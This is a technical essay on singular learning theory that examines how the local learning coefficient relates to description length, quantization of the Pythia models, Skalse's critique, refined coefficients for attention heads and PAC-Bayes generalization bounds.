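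Murfet observed in *Simple versus short* that the classical theory of description length does not cover singular models, and that a general treatment was still missing. He later confirmed that a paper he co-wrote in October 2025 had helped to supply one. Its main theorem states that a two-part code exists whose redundancy is

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

The redundancy is how much longer the message is than it would be with a code built from the true distribution. λ is the global learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The logarithms are natural, so the length is in nats.

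The proof begins with a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most a/n from one on the list, for some constant a. The sender and the receiver both know the list. Each listed distribution gets a code of length −log V, where V is the share of the parameter volume that produces nearly the same distribution, so a distribution that many weight settings can produce has a short code.

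This assignment works because of Kraft's inequality, which guarantees a decodable code with given lengths if the corresponding probabilities add up to at most 1. The volumes around different distributions may overlap, but choosing the list carefully limits the overlap.

The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and transmits the nearest one on the list. The transmitted distribution's divergence from the truth is of order 1/n, so over n examples the second part of the message is longer than the ideal by a bounded amount. The volume around the transmitted distribution lies between constant multiples of the volume around the true one. Substituting ε = a/n into the volume law gives the λ log n and log log n terms.

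A tolerance of order 1/n is the right compromise. Making it g times larger shortens the first part by only about λ log g, but can lengthen the second by an amount proportional to g. Making it much smaller lengthens the first part and barely shortens the second, because the best fit already differs from the truth by about 1/n.

With 60,000 examples, each unit of λ requires about 15.9 bits. A model with 26 weights and λ = 7 would need about 111 bits to leading order, compared with 206 for a regular model of the same size.

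Watanabe's free energy formula contains the same leading terms, and the free energy is the length of a code that averages over all parameters. The new theorem shows that a message identifying one distribution can be equally short to this order.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that examples are independent, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that the model can reproduce the true distribution. Murfet and his co-authors regard the restriction to finitely many outcomes as a convenience. The independence assumption is a more serious problem for text, and they suggest treating each block of text as one example.

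The code length counts the bits needed to pick a distribution from a shared list, so it also differs from the size of a file of weights. Constructing that list for a large network would be impractical. The coefficient describes the whole model, so the theorem does not give the number of bits needed to store one particular trained solution.

### From volume to bits per weight

Quantization reduces the memory needed to store a network by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. Murfet and his co-authors use the LLC to estimate how many bits this requires. Their argument for this estimate is less formal than their argument for the two-part code.

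If the allowed values have spacing h, they divide weight space into cells of volume hᵈ. Rounding is safe if the cell around w* lies inside the region where the excess loss is at most ε. Murfet and his co-authors replace this with a simpler condition, that the cell should have no more volume than the region. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm in the volume law, the largest such cell satisfies

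hᵈ = ε^λ, so h = ε^(λ/d).

The number of values per weight is proportional to 1/h. Taking its logarithm gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

With a million weights and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, an LLC of 100,000 gives 1 bit per weight, and the maximum LLC of 500,000 gives 5 bits.

Including the constant c adds −(log₂ c)/d bits per weight, which is not negligible because log₂ c can be proportional to d. For example, if all million directions have eigenvalue 1, the low-loss region is a million-dimensional ball. A cube with the same volume has sides of about 0.00018. If each weight ranges over an interval of length 1, this corresponds to 12.4 bits per weight, with more of those bits coming from the constant than from the exponent.

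### When the cell does not fit the basin

A quantization cell can have less volume than the basin and still not fit inside it. For example, if K = w₁², with w₂ free and both weights between −½ and ½, the low-loss region at ε = 2⁻¹⁰ is a strip of width 1/16 and length 1. A square cell with the same area has sides of ¼, so rounding can move w₁ by up to 1/8 and raise the loss to 1/64, which is 16 times the tolerance ε.

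The volume does give the right total number of bits here. The strip fills a sixteenth of the square, which corresponds to 4 bits. Using all 4 bits on w₁ and none on w₂ keeps the loss within the tolerance, but using the same spacing for both weights requires 4 bits for each.

For a network with many weights, the average rise in loss is more informative than the worst case. Rounding to the nearest value leaves an error that is roughly uniform between −h/2 and h/2. This is also the error distribution in the average-case analysis of *QuIP* (2023), a method for quantizing language models. Its variance is h²/12, and substituting this for σ² in the noise formula gives an average rise of

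h² · trace(H)/24.

To keep the rise in loss at ε, ordinary rounding needs about ½ log₂(trace(H)/(24ε)) bits per weight. The LLC does not appear in this expression. Halving ε adds half a bit for every weight, no matter how many weights can change without affecting the loss.

In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) analyse the same problem for the output error of a single linear layer. With equal spacing, the error depends on the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. Under the best allocation, called reverse waterfilling, the spacing in each direction is inversely proportional to the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, and directions with sufficiently small eigenvalues get no bits.

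The next table applies these calculations to two networks with a million weights. It assumes that each curved direction coincides with one weight and has eigenvalue 1, that the other directions are completely free, and that every weight ranges over an interval of length 1. The tolerance is again 2⁻¹⁰, and for the two rounding methods it applies to the average rise in loss.

| Bits per weight | 200,000 curved directions, LLC 100,000 | 1,000,000 curved directions, LLC 500,000 |
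|---|---|---|
| (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) | 1 | 5 |
| Volume including the constant | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Equal spacing | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Best spacing in each direction | 2.3 | 12.7 |

As the LLC indicates, the first network is much more compressible, but only if the method can give its 800,000 free weights no bits. Each halving of the tolerance then requires λ/d more bits per weight on average, as in the heuristic. With equal spacing, the networks differ by only 1.2 bits per weight.

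### Rounding that follows the valley

In trained networks the flat directions usually combine many weights, so a method can't ignore some weights and keep others. It can, however, adjust later weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. In the two-weight network with target slope 1, small errors e₁ and e₂ at (1, 1) raise the loss by about ½(e₁ + e₂)². Rounding each weight separately raises the loss by h²/12 on average. If we round w₁ first and then shift w₂ by the opposite of w₁'s rounding error before rounding it, only the second rounding error remains, and the average increase falls to h²/24.

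*QuIP* proves that a procedure of this type is optimal among methods whose adjustments are linear in the earlier errors, with coefficients determined by the Hessian. The procedure's average error depends on the trace of a matrix D from factorizing the Hessian. Each diagonal entry of D is the curvature that remains in one weight when other weights can compensate. The Hessian at (1, 1) has trace 2, but D has trace 1, which explains the halving.

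GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, is equivalent to this procedure. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin et al., 2026) shows that GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from the theoretical limit because it gives every weight the same spacing. The paper's own method varies the spacing from column to column of the weight matrix. If the weights are independent Gaussian variables, this method comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit at high precision, for any covariance of the layer's inputs.

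The difference between GPTQ and WaterSIC can be small in practice. Using input statistics from the language model Llama-3-8B, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculated that GPTQ was within about 0.1 bits of WaterSIC after a random rotation of the coordinates. Good rounding algorithms can therefore come close to using the full volume of the basin, unlike ordinary rounding.

However, that volume depends on more than the LLC. The high-precision limit for a linear layer contains the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue is zero, the layer's output error is a regular quadratic bowl with an LLC of d/2. Two such layers of the same size therefore have equal LLCs, and any difference in the number of bits they need comes from the determinant, which is part of the constant c.

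### Quantizing the Pythia models

Murfet and his co-authors compared estimated LLCs with compressibility in Pythia, a suite of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable.

They rounded every weight to the nearest value on an equally spaced grid between −m and m, moving any weight outside this range to the nearest endpoint. For each number of levels, they chose the m that gave the quantized model the lowest loss. They then recorded the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. This is a large increase, since it multiplies the probability the model gives a typical correct token by about 0.61. They chose this threshold because the loss began to rise sharply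 around it. Other thresholds gave similar curves.

The required number of levels increased with the estimated LLC as training progressed. A straight line accounted for about 98% or more of the variation (R² of about 0.98 or higher), but the fits covered only ranges of checkpoints where the relation looked linear. They also left out the 90,000-step checkpoints of the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models because the quantization algorithm failed on them.

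In the heuristic's formula, the number of bits is proportional to the LLC, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with the LLC, not linearly. The straight-line fits used the number of levels rather than its logarithm. Over a short range, a high R² does not show which form is right. For instance, a straight line fitted to an exponential curve that doubles across the range has an R² of about 0.99.

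A bigger problem is that the estimated LLCs were only in the hundreds, for models with millions or billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, the formula reduces to λ/d bits per weight. An LLC of 500 in the smallest model would give 0.00004 bits, and doubling it would increase the number of levels by only 0.0025%. The experiment allowed only even numbers of levels, so any change it recorded was at least 2 levels. If the estimates are close to the true LLCs, something other than the exponent, such as the constant c, must explain the changes.

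Murfet and his co-authors acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistically low for such large networks. They compare only checkpoints of the same model, using the same sampler settings, hoping that the errors do not affect the comparison. They also regard the close relation with quantization as an independent check on the estimator.

The two measurements may be less independent than this suggests. The estimator used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had an average loss about 3.3 higher than the checkpoint. The estimate therefore reflects how much fairly large random changes to the weights damage the model, and rounding to a coarse grid also changes the weights by a fairly large amount. The two measurements can correlate because both depend on the model's sensitivity to perturbation, so a correlation doesn't establish anything about the limit of small tolerances.

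### Training time and curvature

The estimated LLC rose smoothly with training in all but the smallest Pythia models. As Murfet and his co-authors point out, the curves of the number of levels against the training step therefore looked much like the LLC curves. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training could have produced a similar correlation.

Experiments that did not measure the LLC had already found this trend. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) applied the quantization method GPTQ to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 2, 3 and 4 bits per weight. The increase in loss from quantization was roughly proportional to the number of training tokens to the power 0.53, so doubling the tokens raised it by about 44%. It was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters to the power 0.23. Two other methods gave almost the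 same trends.

Training also makes models more sensitive to random noise. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of each model's initial weights. For a given amount of noise, the harm to the model's predictions increased steadily with the number of training tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that quantization error depends strongly on the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the error stayed fairly constant through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall at the end of training. The amount of training data may therefore not be what increases the error.

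They reproduced this in a model with 160 million parameters. Runs of different lengths, up to 100 billion tokens, all ended with similar quantization error once the learning rate had fallen. The Hessian's trace closely followed the error, staying stable while the learning rate was constant and rising abruptly when the learning rate fell. Higher learning rates led to a lower trace and less quantization error. This is consistent with the formula for ordinary rounding, although GPTQ's error is not simply proportional to the trace because of its compensation.

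Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not measure the LLC, and they do not claim to have shown that curvature causes the error. They warn against drawing conclusions about data from checkpoints of a single training run, because the learning rate can also differ between checkpoints. The same warning applies to the Pythia comparison with the LLC.

A better test would be to train copies of a model on the same number of tokens with different learning rates, then measure the LLC, the Hessian's trace and the quantization error of each. If the error varied with the trace while the LLC stayed the same, curvature would be the better explanation. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the Pythia result.

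### Noise, factorization and pruning in Pythia

Murfet and his co-authors repeated the quantization experiment with m set to the largest absolute weight in the model instead of the value that minimized the loss. The required number of levels still increased with the estimated LLC, but a straight line fitted the data less well. In this version, a single large weight can widen the grid, which leaves fewer levels for the other weights.

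Researchers tested Gaussian noise in two forms. When the noise was proportional to each weight, the amount of noise needed to raise the loss by 0.5 mostly decreased as the estimated LLC increased. When every weight received noise of the same variance, the relation was more complicated. They suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training affected this result.

Proportional noise removes one source of that difficulty because its effect, like adaptive sharpness, does not change when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. But the effects of both forms of noise still depend on curvature, so neither tests the LLC separately from curvature.

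Factorization compresses a network by replacing a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The experiment used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, and discarded the weakest components. It factorized only selected layers, never the first or last layer or two consecutive layers. As training progressed and the estimated LLC rose, most models had to keep a larger fraction of their parameters to stay within the tolerance. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the required fraction levelled off late in training.

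Pruning is harder to connect with the volume argument than quantization is, because discarding components moves the weights in particular directions, possibly a long way from w*, and the LLC describes only the immediate neighbourhood of w*. The evidence again comes from successive checkpoints, so it has the same problem with training time.

Murfet and his co-authors pruned randomly chosen attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. They set the heads' weight matrices to zero, then retrained the remaining weights for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. Retraining can move the network to a different solution, so the final loss depends on more than the neighbourhood of the original weights. They could not identify a reliable threshold because the loss changed too irregularly with the fraction of heads removed,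 and they did not compare the pruning results with the LLC.

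## Dependence on the architecture, the data and the chosen weights

Exact LLCs are hard to compare across models, as the Pythia estimates are. An LLC is defined for one setting of the weights in one architecture, with one loss function and one data distribution. Two settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs, so neither the function nor the task determines the LLC.

The choice of loss alone can change the LLC. If the model y = wx fits data of slope 1 exactly, squared error gives an excess loss proportional to (w − 1)² and an LLC of 1/2. The fourth power of the error gives an excess loss proportional to (w − 1)⁴ and an LLC of 1/4.

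### A complicated function with a low coefficient

Lau and colleagues contrast the LLC with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language only up to a constant. To show that the two measures can disagree, they construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

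Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table, a long list of outputs that no short program can reproduce.

Let D be the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂. If the data come from f₁, the model fits them exactly at w = 1, and the excess loss is ½D(1 − w⁸)². Near w = 1 this is about 32D(1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. If the data come from f₂, the model fits them exactly at w = 0, the excess loss is ½Dw¹⁶, and λ = 1/16.

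With D = 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, w must be within 0.0018 of 1 to reproduce f₁, while any w up to 0.59 reproduces f₂. The lookup table therefore has the lower LLC, although a program for it would be far longer. The table is already built into the model, and the LLC measures only how precisely w must be set.

If we use v = w⁸ as the weight, the model becomes vf₁ + (1 − v)f₂. It can represent the same functions as before, but f₁ and f₂ now both have an LLC of 1/2. The LLC's invariance does not apply because the eighth root is not smooth at zero.

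### Skalse's objection

Lau and colleagues built this example partly in response to Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse starts from the familiar puzzle that a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images, could represent many functions that fit those images and fail on new ones, yet training usually finds a function that works on new images too. Skalse concludes that neural networks must be biased towards simple functions, and asks whether singular learning theory explains this bias.

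According to the theory, the Bayesian posterior eventually favours the solutions with the lowest learning coefficient among those that are equally good. This would explain a preference for simple functions only if weight settings with low coefficients computed simple functions, which no theorem establishes. The theory applies equally to models in which low coefficients go with complicated functions, so the explanation needs a further assumption about how a particular architecture maps weights to functions.

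Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial model that has 15 weights. As the comments under the post describe it, the model is

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The LLC does not favour complicated polynomials, although Skalse argues that the model does, because the weights can move in more directions without changing such a polynomial. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one per coefficient. Each contributes 1/2 to the LLC whether or not the correct coefficient is zero, so every exact solution has an LLC of 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs, and it can reach 11 for a constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. Skalse's post uses a single data point at x = 1, in which case every exact fit has an LLC of 1/2.

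The objection does not depend on this example, because the w⁸ model has the property that Skalse needed. Skalse also proposes another explanation for generalization. Randomly drawn network weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and training by gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing weights at random until they fit the data. If both claims hold, Skalse says, we can explain generalization without singular learning theory.

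### The replies

In the comments, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, given that classical formulas penalize every weight. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data. He agreed that the theory is far from answering that, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also acknowledged that introductory posts had led some readers to believe the theory had settled the second question.

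Lau and colleagues concede the same point. The definition of the LLC implies that a model is biased towards parameters with low LLCs, so they call it tautological to explain simplicity bias by that bias. But they consider the w⁸ model contrived because its weight only blends two functions chosen in advance, whereas the weights of a neural network define the algorithm it runs, much as source code does. They conjecture that for neural networks, and perhaps for a broader class of models, the LLC could be partly independent of the model. Skalse also thinks that low LLCs are almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks, and objects only that the mathematics does not establish this.

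One commenter on Skalse's post sketched an argument for the link. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the model has four, the model's spare unit creates extra free directions around its best solutions, which lowers their coefficients. The tanh networks in Kurumadani's work fit this pattern. With four hidden units and eight weights, the global coefficient is 5/3 if the true network has one unit and 4 if it needs all four. Skalse answered that the commenter had assumed what needs explaining, that small networks describe the world well. The argument still connects low coefficients to one kind of simplicity, measured by the number of units a function requires.

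Another commenter conjectured that learning coefficients in different architectures agree up to a constant after some rescaling, as Kolmogorov complexities in different programming languages do. Skalse pointed out that this is trivially true as stated. The coefficient has a maximum and a minimum within each architecture, so a large enough constant always exists. A useful version would need a constant that stays small as the networks grow.

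### A bound that includes the cost of the model

A later theorem connects the global coefficient with program length. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, study the Solomonoff distribution M. It gives a string of bits the probability that a universal computer's output begins with that string when the computer's input is random. Strings with short programs get high probabilities. For n independent examples Xⁿ, and under Watanabe's conditions, they prove that

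−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1),

where w₀ is an optimal parameter.

The proof constructs a single program that generates data from the model. The program picks a region of weight space at random according to the prior, and narrows it as it runs. By step t, the region is so small that the choice of weights within it changes the log-probability of the next example by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the program runs. The program therefore produces any given dataset with a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's marginal likelihood. The bound follows because this program is one of those that contribute to M.

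The constant term includes the length of the program, and the program includes a description of the model. In a discretized version of the w⁸ model, that description contains the lookup table. If the table takes a million bits, the bound includes all of them, whichever function generated the data. With 60,000 examples, the difference between an LLC of 1/2 and one of 1/16 amounts to only about 7 bits.

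A much shorter program without the table could generate the data from f₁, so the bound is far from tight. The theorem implies that if a model has a short description, fits the data well and has a low λ, then a short program can generate the data. It does not imply that simple data produce a low λ, or that the LLC of one trained solution measures how simple its function is.

### Changing the data at fixed weights

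The excess loss K is an average over the data distribution, so changing the distribution can change the LLC even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and fits the data exactly. If both inputs vary independently, any change to the weights increases the loss, and the LLC is 1. If x₂ is always zero, w₂ has no effect on the loss, and the LLC is 1/2.

If the network reproduces the true distribution at w*, changing the relative frequencies of inputs by bounded factors does not change the exact LLC. At such a w*, moving the weights cannot lower the average loss on any input. Making some inputs up to three times as common therefore multiplies K by at most 3, and constant factors do not affect λ. Removing inputs can lower the LLC but never raise it. None of this is guaranteed if the fit is imperfect, because w* may no longer be a minimum under the new distribution.

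Estimates do change with frequencies, because they depend on how much the loss rises at a finite scale. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this to influence what a network learns. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested sequences of parentheses. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. A network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting parentheses. Accuracy on the omitted sequences is close to 1 for networks that check nesting and close to 0 for those that count.

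Wang and Murfet used 30 trained models to estimate how giving more weight to each training sequence would change the LLC of each type of solution. They then created two new datasets, one with extra "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two surplus closing parentheses at the end, and one with extra "almost equal" sequences, whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ slightly. They measured the LLCs of 15 existing models on the original dataset and both new ones, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

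| Dataset | Estimated LLC of counting models | Estimated LLC of nesting models | Mean accuracy of new models on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Extra almost nested | almost unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| Extra almost equal | somewhat lower | much lower | 0.497 |

The same weights thus had different estimated LLCs on different data, and newly trained models shifted towards whichever solution had become relatively simpler, as measured by the estimated LLC. Wang and Murfet had chosen the almost equal sequences to raise the LLC of counting models. The sequences worked, but the estimates unexpectedly fell for both types of model. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for their linear approximation.

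The retraining results do not prove that the LLC caused the shift. Accurate counting may lower the loss on almost nested sequences, which would push training towards counting even if the posterior played no role. These sequences also occurred, though rarely, in the original data, so the exact LLC of a perfectly fitting network need not have changed.

### Refined coefficients

Since the LLC depends on both the weights that vary and the data, one can choose either to study part of a network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, split the weights into a chosen component v and the rest, u. They freeze u at its trained value u* and let only v vary. They also allow any data distribution q′, with average loss ℓ′. The volume in the definition becomes

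V(ε) = volume of {v near v* : ℓ′(u*, v) − ℓ′(u*, v*) < ε},

and the refined LLC is the exponent of this volume as ε goes to zero. Restricting the weights gives a weight-refined LLC, and changing the data gives a data-refined LLC. To estimate either, they run the usual sampler but update only the weights in v, using examples from q′.

They applied this to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. They examined the words that each head helped to predict, and classified 11 heads as storing common word sequences, two as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word), and one as attending to the current token. The other two were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared. For example, if "Harry Potter" occurs early in a passage, an induction head helps to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

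The weight-refined estimates were similar at first and diverged during training. An automatic clustering of the 16 curves matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more word sequences tended to have higher estimates, while the induction heads, which follow a short general rule, had lower ones. This is some evidence for the conjectured link between the LLC and description length, though it comes from a few heads in one small architecture.

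At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary training text, but on computer code one head's estimate was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They tested this by replacing each head's output with its average and finding the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 text samples, whose predictions worsened most. The tokens affected by the head with the higher estimate involved more punctuation and special characters.

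### What a component's coefficient means

A refined LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains one component while everything else stays fixed, not the component's share of the whole network's LLC. In the two-weight network with target slope 1, each weight on its own has an LLC of 1/2 at (1, 1), and so does the pair, because either weight can compensate for the other. With target slope 0, the pair still has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin, but each weight on its own has an LLC of zero, because changing only one weight never affects the output.

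A component's LLC also doesn't measure how much the network relies on that component. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of two independent inputs, each with mean square 1, and the correct weights are 1 and 0.001. Both weights have an LLC of 1/2, but setting the larger one to zero raises the loss by 0.5, while setting the smaller one to zero raises it by only 0.0000005.

Wang and colleagues interpret data-refined estimates as measuring how much information a component holds about patterns in the chosen data. They expected the induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the full training distribution, and found that they did. But if code is part of the training data and the network predicts perfectly, the exact LLC on code cannot be higher than on the full distribution. The estimates are more likely higher because code often repeats names and syntax, so disturbing an induction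 head raises the average loss more on code.

The trained weights are also unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on code alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may not be at a minimum even for the training distribution. They expect the ranking of their weight-refined estimates to be right, but do not claim that the values are accurate.

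## What theory says about generalization error

The main theorem connecting a learning coefficient with error on new data concerns Bayesian prediction, which averages over many weight settings. Ordinary training produces a single setting, and no known theorem gives its error in terms of the LLC. The published bounds either replace SGD with random sampling or assume that training has ended near an ideal solution.

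### Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian predictor averages the probabilities p(y|x,w) over the posterior distribution of the weights. Its generalization error is its population loss minus the lowest population loss of any single setting. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the expected value of this error as

λ/n + o(1/n),

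where λ is the global learning coefficient and o(1/n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with 1/n as n grows. In a regular model the leading term is d/(2n). The earlier reduced-rank network with 26 weights has a global coefficient of 7, so its error with 60,000 examples would be about 0.00012, compared with 0.00022 for a regular model of the same size.

The formula follows informally from the free energy. The Bayesian predictor's loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from adding that example. On average, the free energy grows like nL(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ minimizes the population loss. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, the expected loss is about L(w₀) + λ/n. The multiplicity affects only smaller terms.

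Watanabe's proof assumes analyticity and relatively finite variance, as does the free energy expansion. Without relatively finite variance, the generalization error may behave differently. The proof also keeps the model fixed while n grows, so its result isn't guaranteed for a network with more weights than training examples.

The generalization gap depends on a different quantity from λ, the singular fluctuation ν. For Bayesian prediction, Watanabe's formulas give an expected gap of about 2ν/n, where ν is half the sum, over the training examples, of the posterior variance of each example's log-probability. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2, but they can differ in a singular model, so a lower λ does not guarantee a smaller gap.

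The theorem has a local version. If the network at w* reproduces the true distribution, one can treat a small ball around w* as the whole model, and the expected error is about λ(w*)/n. This is the error of the posterior-weighted average of the predictions of all the networks in the ball.

### A single network

A single network drawn at random from the posterior does worse on average than the Bayesian predictor. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) relates the errors of both on training data and on new data. Together with Watanabe's formulas, this gives an expected error of about (λ + ν)/n for the single network. In a regular model, this error is d/n, twice the Bayesian error.

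Training usually aims to minimize training loss, which corresponds to maximum likelihood. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) cites Watanabe's theorem that the expected error is then about S/n, where S comes from the maximum of a random process and can be much larger than λ. For example, suppose a regression model can add a multiple of any one of 1,000 uncorrelated features to its output, and the correct multiple is zero. The learning coefficient λ is ½. Maximum likelihood selects the feature that best matches the noise by chance, so its expected error is about 6/n. Bayesian prediction averages over all the features, and its expected error is about 0.5/n.

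The two errors can differ even with only one feature. For example, the models y = cx and y = w³x, with Gaussian noise and a true slope of zero, can represent the same functions, so minimizing the training loss gives the same fitted line and an expected error of 1/(2n) in both. But the LLC is ½ for the first model and 1/6 for the second. The lower LLC improves Bayesian prediction, because a flat prior on w puts more weight on slopes near zero, but it does not reduce the error of a network trained to the minimum loss.

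Murfet and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in small networks that could reproduce the true function. They trained each network by gradient descent, froze its early layers and sampled the 18 weights of the last two layers from an approximate posterior. In four architectures, averaging over the samples reduced the error by 9% to 58% relative to the trained network. They list the relation between SGD and the posterior as an open problem.

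Larsson also notes that there is little reason to expect in advance that methods such as SGD prefer singular solutions. Even if SGD did prefer them, the LLC alone would not determine the error. The excess loss is zero at any global minimum of the population loss, whatever the LLC is, so the LLC can affect the error only through where the trained weights end up around such a minimum.

### A PAC-Bayes bound from the volume law

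PAC-Bayes bounds apply to finite samples and to random weights from any distribution, so they are a natural place to look for a more general result. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, quote an early version by David McAllester for losses between 0 and 1. One first chooses a prior π without looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, every distribution ρ over the weights satisfies

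E_ρ[L(w)] ≤ E_ρ[Lₙ(w)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/p) + (5/2) log n + 8)/(2n − 1)).

KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of ρ from the prior. Unlike π, ρ may depend on the data.

To bring in the LLC, let π be uniform over a bounded weight space W, and let ρ be uniform over the points near w* with K(w) ≤ ε. The density of ρ is 1/V(ε) on this set and the density of π is 1/Vol(W), so

KL(ρ‖π) = log(Vol(W)/V(ε)).

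At ε = 1/n, the volume law turns this into

λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(Vol(W)/c).

For the reduced-rank network with λ = 7 and 60,000 examples, the first term is 77, compared with 143 for a regular model with 26 weights. With p = 0.05 and the constant left out, the square root is 0.031 for the network and 0.039 for the regular model. The relative difference is much smaller here because of the other terms and the square root.

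One problem is that the set is defined using the population loss, which is unknown. The bound is also circular for this choice of ρ, because every network in the set has a population loss within 1/n of L(w*) by definition.

### From the low-loss set to a usable posterior

The set becomes useful as a comparison. The Gibbs posterior weights each setting by the prior times exp(−ωnLₙ(w)), where ω controls how strongly the data count. It has the lowest possible value of

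E_ρ[Lₙ(w)] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ωn).

Its value therefore cannot exceed that of the uniform distribution on the low-loss set, which is at most about L(w*) + 1/n + λ log n/(ωn) on average over training samples. Sampling from the Gibbs posterior does not require knowing the low-loss set. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* contains an earlier form of the argument, which measures complexity as minus the logarithm of the prior probability that the population loss is within η of its minimum.

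Wang and Yang turn this idea into a bound on the population loss. They assume that the excess loss on single examples varies little for settings whose average excess loss is small, much as relatively finite variance requires. With probability at least 1 − p, the average excess loss under the Gibbs posterior is then at most

(A/n)[λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/p) + C₀].

A depends on ω, the loss and the noise, and C₀ does not depend on n. The bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for McAllester's.

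The bound is still loose. For squared error with noise of variance 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, the paper's formulas give A = 144 at the best ω. With λ = 7 and 60,000 examples, the λ log n term alone adds 0.18 to the bound.

C₀ can also grow with the size of the model. One of their applications is matrix completion, which recovers a d₁ × d₂ matrix from some of its entries by writing it as a product of two smaller matrices with inner dimension H. The model has H(d₁ + d₂) weights, but their estimate of C₀ grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. The learning coefficient dominates only when log n is large enough to outweigh C₀.

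For ReLU networks, the global coefficient λ is known to be at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that can generate the data. If that network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5 even if the trained network has a million weights. This bound requires that the larger network can reproduce the truth exactly. The result also concerns weights drawn from a Gibbs posterior over the whole parameter space, so it does not give different errors for different SGD solutions.

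### Gaussian posteriors and weight norms

Most PAC-Bayes work on neural networks uses a Gaussian ρ centred on the trained weights ŵ, with variance σ² in every direction. If the prior is a Gaussian of the same variance centred on zero, the divergence is |ŵ|²/(2σ²). The noise raises the training loss in proportion to the Hessian's trace, so the bound contains a curvature term and a norm term, but not the LLC, and σ sets the balance between the two terms.

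In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) apply such a bound to small transformers that compute functions of bit strings. They construct weights that compute the function exactly and calculate the norm and curvature of this solution. Their theorem covers any trained network that fits the data and whose norm and curvature are no larger than those of the constructed solution. They assume that training finds such a network, but do not prove this for SGD. In their experiments, the trained networks' norms and curvatures were about a hundred times smaller than those of the constructed solution.

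For one function of 20 bits, the bound became informative at 8,192 examples, but only when part of the formula was replaced with a measured value. The purely theoretical version needed about two billion examples.

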